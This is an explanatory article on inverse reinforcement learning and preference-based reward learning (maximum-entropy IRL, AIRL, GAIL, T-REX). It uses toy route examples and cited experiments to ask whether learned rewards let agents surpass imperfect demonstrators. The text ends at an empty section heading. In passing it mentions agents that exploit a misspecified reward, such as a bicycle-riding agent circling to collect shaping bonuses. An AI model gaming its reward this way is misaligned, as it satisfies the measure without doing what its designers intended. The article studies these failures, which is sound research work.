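# Inverse reinforcement learning and preference-based reward learning: can agents surpass their demonstrators?

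## Learning from imperfect demonstrations: the basic ideas

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Preference-based reward learning instead infers a reward from a judge's opinions about which of two behaviours is better. In both cases, an engineer can then train a new agent to maximise the learned reward. The demonstrator, the person or program whose behaviour the agent learns from, is often mediocre. For example, someone steering a robot arm by remote control may know what a tidy table looks like but still knock over the glasses. If an algorithm could infer the aim from the clumsy attempt, a new agent might pursue that aim more skilfully than the demonstrator.

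Researchers have algorithms learn rewards from data because rewards are hard to write by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to write one. An agent trained on a rough substitute may score well without doing what its designers meant.

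### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state (perhaps partly by chance), and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions the agent passes through. Its return is the sum of its rewards, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

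G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it arrives now and about 3.5 if it arrives ten steps later. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The true reward is the one ultimately used to judge performance, and the learning agent never sees it in any of the methods discussed here.

Most experiments use MuJoCo or Atari games. MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which researchers train simulated robots, typically to run forward without falling over. The Atari games are old console games that an agent plays from screen images. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) reports that each Atari input contains 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for MuJoCo's Humanoid robot.

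A much smaller task can show the main difficulties. In it, a robot can cross a room by a slow, medium or fast route, at speeds of 1, 2 and 3, with true returns of 2, 5 and 9. The learner can observe the speeds but not the returns. Demonstrator P takes the slow route 70% of the time and the medium route 30%, for an average return of 2.9. Demonstrator Q takes the fast route 60% of the time, the medium route 30% and the slow route 10%, for an average return of 7.1.

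### Why copying stops at the demonstrator's level

The simplest way to learn from P or Q is behavioural cloning, which ignores rewards and uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action in each state. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure success by regret, the demonstrator's expected return minus the clone's, and stress that the demonstrator's policy need not be optimal. A perfect clone of P has zero regret because it earns the same expected return as P, 2.9.

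For years the main worry was that a clone would do worse than its demonstrator. It makes a small mistake, reaches a state the demonstrator never visited, has no example to follow there, and errs again. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recounts that Ross and colleagues formalised this problem in 2011 and showed that the learner can recover if the demonstrator stays available to suggest actions in the states the learner actually reaches. In the classic analysis, where every step can carry reward, the clone's loss can grow with the square of the task's length, so a task ten times as long can lose a hundred times as much reward.

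Foster and colleagues found that this bound is often too pessimistic. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the demonstrator's actions. For a deterministic demonstrator whose rule stays the same over time, they proved a bound that grows only in proportion to the length of the task. In their tests on a MuJoCo walker and the Atari game Beam Rider, with rewards normalised for length, the clone's shortfall did not grow as tasks got longer. These results suggest that cloning can come closer to the demonstrator's level than the earlier bound implied, but they don't show how to exceed it.

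*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the demonstrator's level as a performance "ceiling" that remains even with perfect imitation. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give a short proof for a simple case. Suppose several experts produce the data, and a randomly chosen expert answers each input. With unlimited data, a perfect imitator reproduces the average of the experts' answer probabilities. Its expected reward is therefore the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's. The proof treats each decision separately and assumes that the imitator's earlier choices do not affect later inputs, so the case is simpler than a robot's, where they do.

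The same paper describes an exception, which is possible because a model need not choose actions in the proportions it has learned. Sampling at a low "temperature" shifts probability towards the likeliest answer, which works like a majority vote. If the experts make different mistakes but agree on good moves, the mistakes are outvoted. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300, and at a temperature near zero both models played at around 1500. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating, which they connect to a lack of diversity in its data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two other ways for an imitator to outperform its sources: pooling specialists who mostly stick to their own subjects, and combining separate pieces of knowledge. Its framework does not cover the discovery of new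 skills.

The vote helps only when the most common choice is a good one. A clone of Q that always takes Q's favourite route earns 9. A clone of P that always makes P's most common choice goes slowly every time and earns 2, which is less than P's own average, because P's mistake is a habit rather than a random error. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) expect a clone usually to match the demonstrator's average, and at best to do slightly better, when the demonstrator errs roughly uniformly at random.

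### Learning the aim from behaviour or from comparisons

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes imitation, which is about how the demonstrator acts, from IRL, which is about why. An IRL method first infers a reward that accounts for the behaviour, then uses reinforcement learning to search for a policy that does well under that reward. This search can in principle find behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

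Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the demonstrator behaved optimally and looked for a reward that would make its behaviour the best choice. If the demonstrator was bad at the task, the inferred reward will favour its mistakes. An influential 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng, given unlimited data, earns the same return as the demonstrator in the original environment and, as Tucker and colleagues note, does not surpass it.

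Later methods stopped assuming that the demonstrator is perfect. Maximum-entropy IRL treats better behaviour as exponentially more likely, so a demonstrator may sometimes choose badly. This work led to GAIL and AIRL, two adversarial methods that train a classifier to tell the agent from the demonstrator. Researchers disagree about how much the change achieves. Tucker and colleagues write that an agent which optimises the resulting reward can do better than the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that such methods cope with limited and occasional errors but still look for a reward that "justifies" the demonstrations, which ties the agent to the demonstrator's level. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because both positions allow for a demonstrator like Q, who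 mostly does well and sometimes slips, while the hard case is P.

Learning from comparisons avoids the assumption that people do what they value. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could never produce, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained an agent on it while they were still collecting more. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip without any demonstrations.

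A judge can also compare demonstrations. Brown and colleagues' T-REX method starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best and looks for a reward that gives higher-ranked trajectories higher returns. For P, such a ranking would conflict with how often each route is chosen, because P takes the slow route more than twice as often as the medium one, while a judge who knew the true returns would rank medium above slow.

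### Three yardsticks for surpassing a demonstrator

To surpass a demonstrator is to achieve a higher true return than the demonstrations, but a set of demonstrations has more than one return. Brown and colleagues, in the paper on automatic rankings, separate two claims. An agent may have a higher expected true return than the demonstrations' average, or a higher one than the best single demonstration. A third yardstick is the return of an optimal policy, the most that anyone could achieve. For the robot in the room, supposing that P and Q each leave enough demonstrations to show all their habits, the figures are these:

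| Demonstrator | Average of the demonstrations | Best demonstration | Best achievable return |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.9 | 5 | 9 |
| Q | 7.1 | 9 | 9 |

An agent that always takes the medium route earns 5. This is 72% more than P's average, but it only equals P's best demonstration and is below Q's average. No agent can surpass Q's best demonstration, because Q sometimes takes the best route. An agent can improve on the demonstrator's average by at most 6.1 for P and 1.9 for Q, so a large gain may reflect a weak demonstrator as much as a strong algorithm.

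Published results also need careful reading, because an agent can beat the average demonstration without beating the best one. In one Atari comparison by Brown and colleagues, a behavioural clone scored 8.6 at Pong, above the demonstrations' average of 3.7 but below the best demonstration's 14.0. The clone's own scores had a standard deviation of 9.5, about twice its lead over the average.

The mix of demonstrations also affects how easily an agent can beat their average. For the T-REX experiments, Brown and colleagues collected twelve Atari demonstrations per game from an agent at successive stages of its training, so the poor early runs lower the average. On Space Invaders, the demonstrations averaged 332.9 and the best scored 600. GAIL scored 370.2, which is above the average but far below the best. However, GAIL had learned from different data, ten runs of the training snapshot that produced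 the best demonstration, so scoring above 332.9 does not show that it outperformed the runs it imitated.

The best demonstration is also an awkward standard because it is a single, possibly lucky run. Researchers usually compare it with an agent's average over many runs, which makes the test strict. The chess study instead uses the average performance of the best individual expert. This is sensible when many people supply the data, but it differs from the best game that any of them played.

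### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even a flawless demonstrator leaves the reward uncertain, a problem called reward ambiguity. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every route across the room returns 0, so P's habits, Q's habits and standing still are all optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to IRL, points out that this reward is therefore always a possible solution. More data would not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell (1998) with observing that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

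One strict comparison is enough to get rid of the all-zero reward, because a reward that gives every trajectory the same return cannot explain why one is better than another. Other ambiguities are harder to remove. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied what happens when a designer adds extra reward to guide an agent, a practice known as shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

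γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Whatever potentials the designer picks, the optimal policy stays the same.

Some arithmetic shows why. Let γ be 0.9, and give the middle of the room a potential of 10 and both the doorway and the far wall a potential of 0. Stepping from the doorway to the middle earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Stepping from there to the far wall brings a penalty of 10, which is discounted to 9 because it comes one step later, so the total is zero. The robot also gains nothing by waiting in the middle for ever, because each step of waiting brings a penalty of 1, and the discounted penalties add up to 9. In general, the bonuses cancel along the way and leave only −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the robot started and not on what it did. They cancel this way only if the task runs for ever or finishes in an absorbing state, one the agent cannot leave, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving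 Reward Shaping* (2025) explains. If the task instead stops at a time limit while the robot is in the middle, the robot keeps its bonus.

Other kinds of bonuses can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, retells the story of an agent learning to ride a bicycle that rode in circles because its reward was badly shaped. If an agent is rewarded for approaching a goal but not penalized for moving away, it gains more reward with every lap.

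The theorem allows reward designers to help the agent along, but it creates a problem for anyone trying to infer a reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that IRL cannot in general distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, since all of them lead to the same optimal behaviour. This is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. But suppose the learned reward attaches the bonus of 9 to the action "go forward" at the doorway, because going forward used to lead to the middle of the room. If the furniture is moved so that going forward leads into a corner, the action still earns 9, and the optimal policy under the learned reward may now be a bad one.

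Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains when different kinds of data are unlimited. If the demonstrator errs in a known way, with the probability of each action growing exponentially with its value, demonstrations cannot reveal potential-based shaping. They also cannot reveal a shift of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leaves the average unchanged. Comparisons of trajectory fragments of every length, however, determine the reward of every transition that can occur, provided the judge makes mistakes at exactly the rate the model assumes. Short fragments help because a bonus that cancels over a whole trajectory is still visible in a single step. If the judge compares only complete trajectories that begin in an initial state, some shaping remains undetected.

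Real judges do not err at exactly the assumed rate, and nobody has unlimited comparisons. A ranking of P's demonstrations is far from that ideal because it only places the medium route above the slow one and omits the fast route, which P never takes. A reward could give the fast route 9 or −9 and still fit the ranking. To surpass P's best demonstration, an agent needs a reward that correctly scores a kind of behaviour absent from the data. Researchers call this reward extrapolation.

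## What adversarial inverse reinforcement learning recovers

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) fits the statistical model of maximum-entropy IRL in environments that are too large for an exact calculation. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the model. When actions have predictable results, it gives a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) the probability

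P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z.

The normalising constant Z, the sum of exp(R(τ)) over every possible trajectory, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. If the robot crossing the room followed this model with the true returns of 2, 5 and 9, it would take the medium route about 20 times as often as the slow one, and the fast route about 55 times as often as the medium one.

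### Why the normalising constant is hard to compute

Maximum-entropy IRL searches for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. The log-probability of one demonstration τ is R(τ) − log Z, where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Raising the reward of the demonstrated trajectory increases the first term, but raising the reward of the other trajectories increases Z and cancels the gain. The learner therefore has to compute Z, or at least how Z changes with the reward. A task with five actions and a hundred steps has about 10⁷⁰ possible action sequences, and Z changes whenever the reward does.

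Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing the paths by working backwards from the end of the task, adding up the exponentiated rewards of the remaining paths state by state. This requires a manageable number of states and a known map. They had both, because they were modelling the routes of 25 taxi drivers through Pittsburgh's road network, represented as some 300,000 road segments. On average, the predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the routes drivers took, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

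Their reward was a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. With such a reward, the model fits best when its average feature counts equal the demonstrator's. If the true reward is also a weighted sum of those features, an agent that behaves as the fitted model predicts earns the same average return as the demonstrator. That is desirable for predicting what taxi drivers will do, but an agent must depart from the fitted model to surpass them.

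A simulated robot has continuous states and physics unknown to the learner, so the learner has to estimate Z from samples. It runs a policy q and averages exp(R(τ))/q(τ) over the resulting trajectories, where dividing by q(τ) corrects for how often the policy produces each one. The estimate is unreliable if q rarely produces high-reward trajectories. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) explains that the ideal q produces trajectories in proportion to exp(R(τ)). The learner can approximate this policy by training one to maximise the current reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The learner then alternates between improving the reward and improving the policy.

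Finn and colleagues proved that this procedure is equivalent to training a kind of generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Here the policy is the generator, the demonstrations are the real data, and the reward is part of the discriminator.

### The training loop

The discriminator in that proof classifies whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues implemented it, it overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor learning signal. Their own method, AIRL, classifies single steps. For an action a in state s, the discriminator's output is

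D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)).

D estimates the probability that the step came from the demonstrator. The program knows π(a|s), the agent's current probability of taking the action, and simply inserts it, so training the discriminator means adjusting f. The loop has four steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy and records its trajectories.
2. The discriminator trains by logistic regression to separate the demonstrator's steps from the agent's.
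3. The program gives each step the reward log D − log(1 − D).
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more of this reward, and the loop begins again.

Substituting the formula for D into step 3 gives the reward f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the agent maximises f plus an entropy bonus, as Finn and colleagues' ideal sampler does.

Demonstrator P shows how this works. Treat the choice of route as a single action, let the agent start by choosing all three routes equally often, and suppose the discriminator has unlimited data. The first round then looks like this:

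| Route | P's probability | Agent's probability | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| Fast | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | unboundedly low |

The agent takes the slow route more often and stops taking the fast one, which has the highest true return. Once it takes the slow route 70% of the time and the medium route 30%, D is 0.5 for both and their rewards are zero.

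### What is left when training ends

With unlimited data, the best discriminator outputs the fraction of steps of each kind that came from the demonstrator. If training succeeds, the agent behaves exactly like the demonstrator, so this fraction is 1/2 everywhere. D equals 1/2 only when exp(f) equals π, and π now equals the demonstrator's policy π_E. Therefore

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s).

At the optimum, AIRL has learned the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities.

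Fu and colleagues interpret this as the advantage function of an optimal policy, which measures an action's value relative to that of the state. Let Q(s, a) be the return, including entropy bonuses, from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. In reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, the value of the state is V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions, and the optimal policy takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The logarithm of that probability is Q − V, the advantage, so f is the advantage if the demonstrator follows this policy.

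P does not follow it. With returns of 2, 5 and 9, the value of the starting position is about 9.02, so the advantages are −7.02 for the slow route, −4.02 for the medium one and −0.02 for the fast one. A demonstrator who was optimal in this sense would take the fast route 98% of the time. AIRL trained on P learns −0.36 for the slow route, −1.20 for the medium one and a number that keeps falling for the fast one, which reverses the order of the advantages.

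The problem would not show up in the fit. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the logarithm of the observed policy a "trivial estimator" of the reward. This estimator fits any behaviour perfectly, including bad behaviour, but generally differs from the true reward. Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from choices.

GAIL runs a similar loop, but its discriminator is an ordinary classifier that outputs D directly. Ho and Ermon introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) and showed that it trains a policy to visit each combination of state and action as often as the demonstrator does, and that it can imitate a demonstrator exactly. When it succeeds, its discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input. Any reward calculated from that output is constant, so a new agent cannot learn a task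 from it.

Saving GAIL's discriminator from earlier in training would not help much, because its output depends on what the agent was doing at the time. In the table above, the medium route has a negative reward only because the agent takes it slightly more often than P does. AIRL accounts for the agent's behaviour separately, through π, so f is still informative when the two policies match. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) accordingly says that GAIL is not fully an IRL method, although it discusses GAIL alongside IRL methods.

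A reward learned with AIRL can still be hard to reuse. By the end of training the agent no longer makes beginners' mistakes, so the discriminator is no longer trained on them and f can stop scoring them correctly. A new agent trained from scratch makes those mistakes again. Fu and colleagues reduced the problem by training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

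### Separating the reward from the environment

Even with an excellent demonstrator, log π_E favours the actions that were good in the training environment, so it can mislead a new agent once the furniture moves. Fu and colleagues therefore restrict f to the form

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The terms with h have the form of potential-based shaping, the bonuses that cancel along a trajectory. The hope is that h will absorb the shaping and leave g as a reward that works elsewhere.

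The reason to expect this is that the advantage has the same form. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state, the advantage of moving from s to s′ is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). So g = r and h = V is one solution. To see whether there are others, set the two expressions equal and rearrange:

g(s) − r(s) + V(s) − h(s) = γ(V(s′) − h(s′)).

The left side does not depend on s′, so V − h must be the same for every state that can follow s. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them. Fu and colleagues assume that chains of these links connect all the states in the environment. V − h is then the same number c everywhere, and the equation reduces to g(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)c. So g is the true reward shifted by a constant, which does not change the best policy if the task never ends.

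This result requires a deterministic environment, linked states, a true reward that depends only on the state, and a demonstrator who is optimal in the sense above. Many real rewards depend on actions, for example when a robot is penalised for the energy it uses. Rawat and Rust explain that a change in g can then offset a change in h, so the data no longer determine either. They describe one solution, from a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialised fiction. Readers can always stop, and the study assumes that stopping has a reward of zero. Fixing the reward of one action lets AIRL recover the value of reading on, even though that value depends on an action.

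### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested the split by learning a reward in one environment and training a new agent on it in another. They began with random 16-state environments in which only one state had a reward. AIRL with a state-only g recovered the true reward, and an agent trained on it in an environment with new transitions learned an optimal policy. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead, and the new agent did only slightly better than acting at random.

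In a second test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze by passing to the left of a wall during training and to the right of it afterwards. State-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently. New agents trained on rewards that could depend on actions followed the old path, which the wall now blocked.

The hardest test used MuJoCo's "ant", a simulated four-legged robot. The demonstrator ran forwards on four legs, and the researchers then shrank and disabled the two front legs. These are the mean scores over five runs:

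| What the ant received | Score with two disabled legs |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| A reward from the whole-trajectory method, state-only | −43.4 |
| The policy GAIL learned on four legs | −58.8 |

The ant trained on AIRL's reward learned to turn its body and crawl on its hind legs, which nobody had demonstrated. This is good evidence that the reward captured something about moving forwards and not just the demonstrator's gait. But the ant scored only 41% of what training on the true reward achieved.

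The comparison with GAIL also unfairly favours AIRL, because the AIRL agent was retrained with its new body and the GAIL policy was not. The whole-trajectory method is a fairer comparison because its agents were retrained too, although it had already done badly in the original tasks. All the demonstrators were agents trained on the true reward, so the experiments test whether the aim AIRL infers from a good demonstrator still works in a changed environment, not whether AIRL can find a better aim than a poor demonstrator's behaviour suggests.

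### When a learned reward transfers

Other researchers had trouble reproducing good transfer with AIRL, and some blamed the condition that all states be linked. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where that condition is too weak. From a middle state, the agent moves left, moves right or stays put, each with probability 1/3, and it can never leave the left or right state. The middle state links all three, but potentials of 0, 0.5 and 1 for the left, middle and right states stay the same on average from one step to the next, so averages alone cannot rule them out. The paper proposes a stricter condition, under which only a constant potential stays the same on average: rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number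 of states.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then show that large random transition matrices almost always meet this condition. They conclude that AIRL's framework is sound and that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithms used with it.

This conclusion is too strong, because the condition does not guarantee transfer. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) contains a counterexample, built for another purpose. Its environment has two states, and the next state is the first one with probability 75% whatever the agent does. This environment meets both the linking condition and the rank condition. But because the agent's actions have no effect, a demonstrator with an entropy bonus acts at random whatever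 its reward. The true reward and its exact opposite therefore explain this behaviour equally well.

The practical advice from the two papers by Zhang and colleagues is better supported. They learned the reward with the PPO algorithm and then trained the new agent with SAC. In the 2024 paper on rethinking AIRL, this combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in five transfers between mazes and between ants, while rewards learned with SAC did badly. They attribute this to the entropy bonus that SAC adds to the agent's objective. If the demonstrator was maximising its return without such a bonus, the learned reward has to compensate for the bonus in a way that depends on the training environment.

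Watching the demonstrator in more than one environment is a more direct remedy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments can give a reward that transfers to any other, while one environment guarantees transfer only to similar ones. The two environments have to differ substantially. They extended their example with a second environment in which one action has a slight effect. The pair identifies the reward in principle, but the opposite reward still fits both environments almost perfectly. A learner with a finite number of demonstrations might choose the opposite reward, which leads to very poor behaviour in a third environment where actions have large effects.

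Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where to watch the demonstrator. They used small random environments with 20 states and five actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and measured the largest shortfall from optimal performance across 1,000 new environments. The table gives the results for the more varied of two training sets, multiplied by 100, so lower is better:

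| Method | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|
| IRL, choosing among ten environments | 12.63 |
| IRL, rotating through the ten | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 96.06 |

Here new agents trained on GAIL's reward in each environment, which removes the unfairness in the ant comparison, and GAIL still came last. Also surprisingly, copying the demonstrator's actions worked better than inferring a reward from one environment. The inferred rewards could depend on actions, unlike AIRL's state-only rewards, so this result doesn't show how AIRL would compare. It does show that a learned reward doesn't always transfer better than copying. In a separate test, the learner often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another.

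*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the effect of errors from the first environment on transfer to a second by solving for behaviour in both together. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) still describes transfer as unreliable for new combinations of environment and goal. Its method learns separate representations of environment and goal.

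Most of this theory assumes that the demonstrator is optimal apart from the randomness that the entropy bonus encourages. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, as well as Villin and colleagues, extend their results to worse demonstrators by adding an error term. Villin and colleagues find that this term is proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal, which is reassuring for a nearly optimal demonstrator but not for one like P.

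### Random mistakes and consistent ones

What an agent gains from f = log π_E depends on how it uses it. During AIRL's training the agent maximises the average of f − log π, which is the average of log(π_E/π). This is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the agent copies the demonstrator exactly. A new agent trained on f with the same entropy bonus therefore ends up at the demonstrator's average. An agent that drops the bonus and maximises f alone always takes the demonstrator's most common route:

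| Demonstrator | f for slow, medium, fast | Return with the entropy bonus | Return from maximising f alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.36, −1.20, unboundedly low | 2.9 | 2 |
| Q | −2.30, −1.20, −0.51 | 7.1 | 9 |

With half the entropy bonus, the agent's returns are intermediate, at about 2.5 after learning from P and 8.1 after learning from Q. As the bonus shrinks, the agent improves more on Q and falls further below P. The improvement that Tucker and colleagues expect from maximum-entropy IRL therefore requires a demonstrator like Q and a smaller entropy bonus than the model assumes.

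A simpler reward, a single weight w multiplied by speed, relates the fast route to the medium one, which f does not. Learning this reward from P still does not lead to the fast route. P's average speed is 1.3, and the model matches this when w is about −1.34. The negative weight penalises speed, so the fast route gets the lowest reward, −4.02. An agent that maximises this reward goes slowly and gets a true return of 2. With the entropy bonus, it gets 2.95, slightly more than P's 2.9, because true returns do not rise in exact proportion to speed. For Q, the same calculation gives a weight of +0.83, and maximising the reward leads to the fast route.

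Splitting f into g and h does not help P either. The h terms cancel along each route, so the total of g must still be 0.85 higher for the slow route than for the medium one, which is the difference between P's log-probabilities for the two routes. The split can remove the environment's effects from a reward, but P's habit has nothing to do with the environment.

Random mistakes are different because they are usually not the most common choice. If a demonstrator chose correctly 80% of the time in a 50-step task, and each mistake lost a point without affecting later steps, only about one attempt in 70,000 would be perfect. A hundred demonstrations would almost certainly all contain mistakes, but they would still show which action is most common at each step. An agent that always took that action would make no mistakes and would beat even the best demonstration. In a task this simple, a behavioural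 clone that always chose the most common action would do just as well. A learned reward is more useful when the agent must weigh the consequences of one step against those of another, or when the environment changes.

Mistakes have to be random in each situation, not just rare overall. A person steering a robot arm might succeed in nine attempts out of ten but knock over a glass every time it stands on the left. Knocking the glass over is then the demonstrator's usual behaviour in that situation, so f will favour it.

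Combining several demonstrators can make one person's habit a minority choice, but only if enough of the others do better. If P and Q provide equal numbers of demonstrations, 40% of the routes are slow, 30% medium and 30% fast. An agent that maximises f therefore still takes the slow route and earns 2, although the demonstrations average 5. If Q provides two demonstrations for each one from P, the fast route becomes the most common, at 40%, and the agent earns 9.

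## What ranking-based reward learning recovers

A ranking can correct a habit that AIRL would copy into its reward. If P ranks the medium runs above the slow ones, a reward that fits this order will not favour the slow route, however often P takes it. Brown and colleagues' T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) fits a reward to the ranking, then trains a new agent on that reward.

### Fitting a reward to a ranking

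T-REX trains a neural network that takes one observation and outputs a predicted reward. Adding up these outputs along a trajectory gives its predicted return, Ĵ. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the predicted returns of trajectories i and j into the probability that j is the better one:

P(j beats i) = exp(Ĵ(j)) / (exp(Ĵ(i)) + exp(Ĵ(j))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two returns. A tie gives 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the higher-ranked trajectory. If that trajectory is one point ahead, the loss is 0.31; if the two are level, it is 0.69; and if it is one point behind, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over many pairs, and the pairs it gets most wrong have the largest effect.

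The exponentials are the same as in maximum-entropy IRL, but the denominator sums over two trajectories instead of every possible one. The learner has no large normalising constant to estimate, so it doesn't have to run a policy while it fits the reward. Reward learning becomes ordinary classification of stored data. The network takes only observations as input, so T-REX doesn't need the demonstrator's actions, and a ranked set of videos would be enough. AIRL needs both the actions and access to the environment.

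In the second stage, T-REX freezes the reward and passes it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO in Brown and colleagues' experiments). This stage does need either the environment or a large set of recorded behaviour. *TROFI* (2025) trains an agent from recordings alone by fitting a T-REX reward to a ranked part of a dataset and using it to label every state in the rest.

Some engineering choices affect what the reward means. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues averaged the outputs of five networks and added the simulator's usual penalty for large joint forces. The agent's reward was therefore partly hand-written, although they checked that the penalty alone did not make a robot move forwards. For the Atari games, they hid the score and the number of lives because the network might otherwise just learn to read the score.

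### Snippets that inherit a rank

Twelve demonstrations make 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that has to interpret images. T-REX therefore cuts random snippets of equal length from two trajectories and labels the one from the higher-ranked trajectory as better. The robot experiments used 5,000 pairs of 50-step snippets from trajectories of 1,000 steps. The experiments on most of the Atari games used 6,000 pairs, with each snippet 50 to 100 observations long.

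Many of these labels are wrong, because the worse run can still contain the better snippet. Suppose a strong player scores in 60% of snippets and a weak one in 40%. In a random pair, only the strong player's snippet contains a score 36% of the time, and only the weak player's does 16% of the time. In the remaining 48%, the two are equal. The best-fitting reward for a score is log(0.36/0.16), or about 0.81. Random label errors make this reward smaller than it would be if the strong player's snippet were always better, but they don't change its sign.

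Systematic errors are more serious. If the later part of a game looks more advanced, a late snippet from a poor run may look better than an early snippet from a good one. Brown and colleagues avoided such pairs by requiring the snippet from the worse run to start no later than the snippet from the better run, and found that this worked better than choosing both snippets at random. They suggest that the rule also encourages rewards that rise as the player makes progress. But the learned reward may also give some credit to anything that tends to appear later in a game, whether or not it reflects good play.

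Snippets can also be too short. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained with short snippets scored no points, so the researchers compared whole games and kept only one frame in every three to six. *SPLASH!* (2025) suggests that T-REX struggles with long games such as Montezuma's Revenge partly because different sections of a long task are hard to compare.

Because the two snippets in a pair have equal length, adding a constant to every step's reward also leaves the loss unchanged, since both totals rise by the same amount. This is harmless when every run lasts equally long, but in a game that ends when the player dies, a positive constant rewards staying alive. The Atari version of T-REX squeezes each predicted reward into the range from 0 to 1 before training the agent, so every extra step adds reward, even one the network rated poorly.

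### What the ranking of P's routes determines

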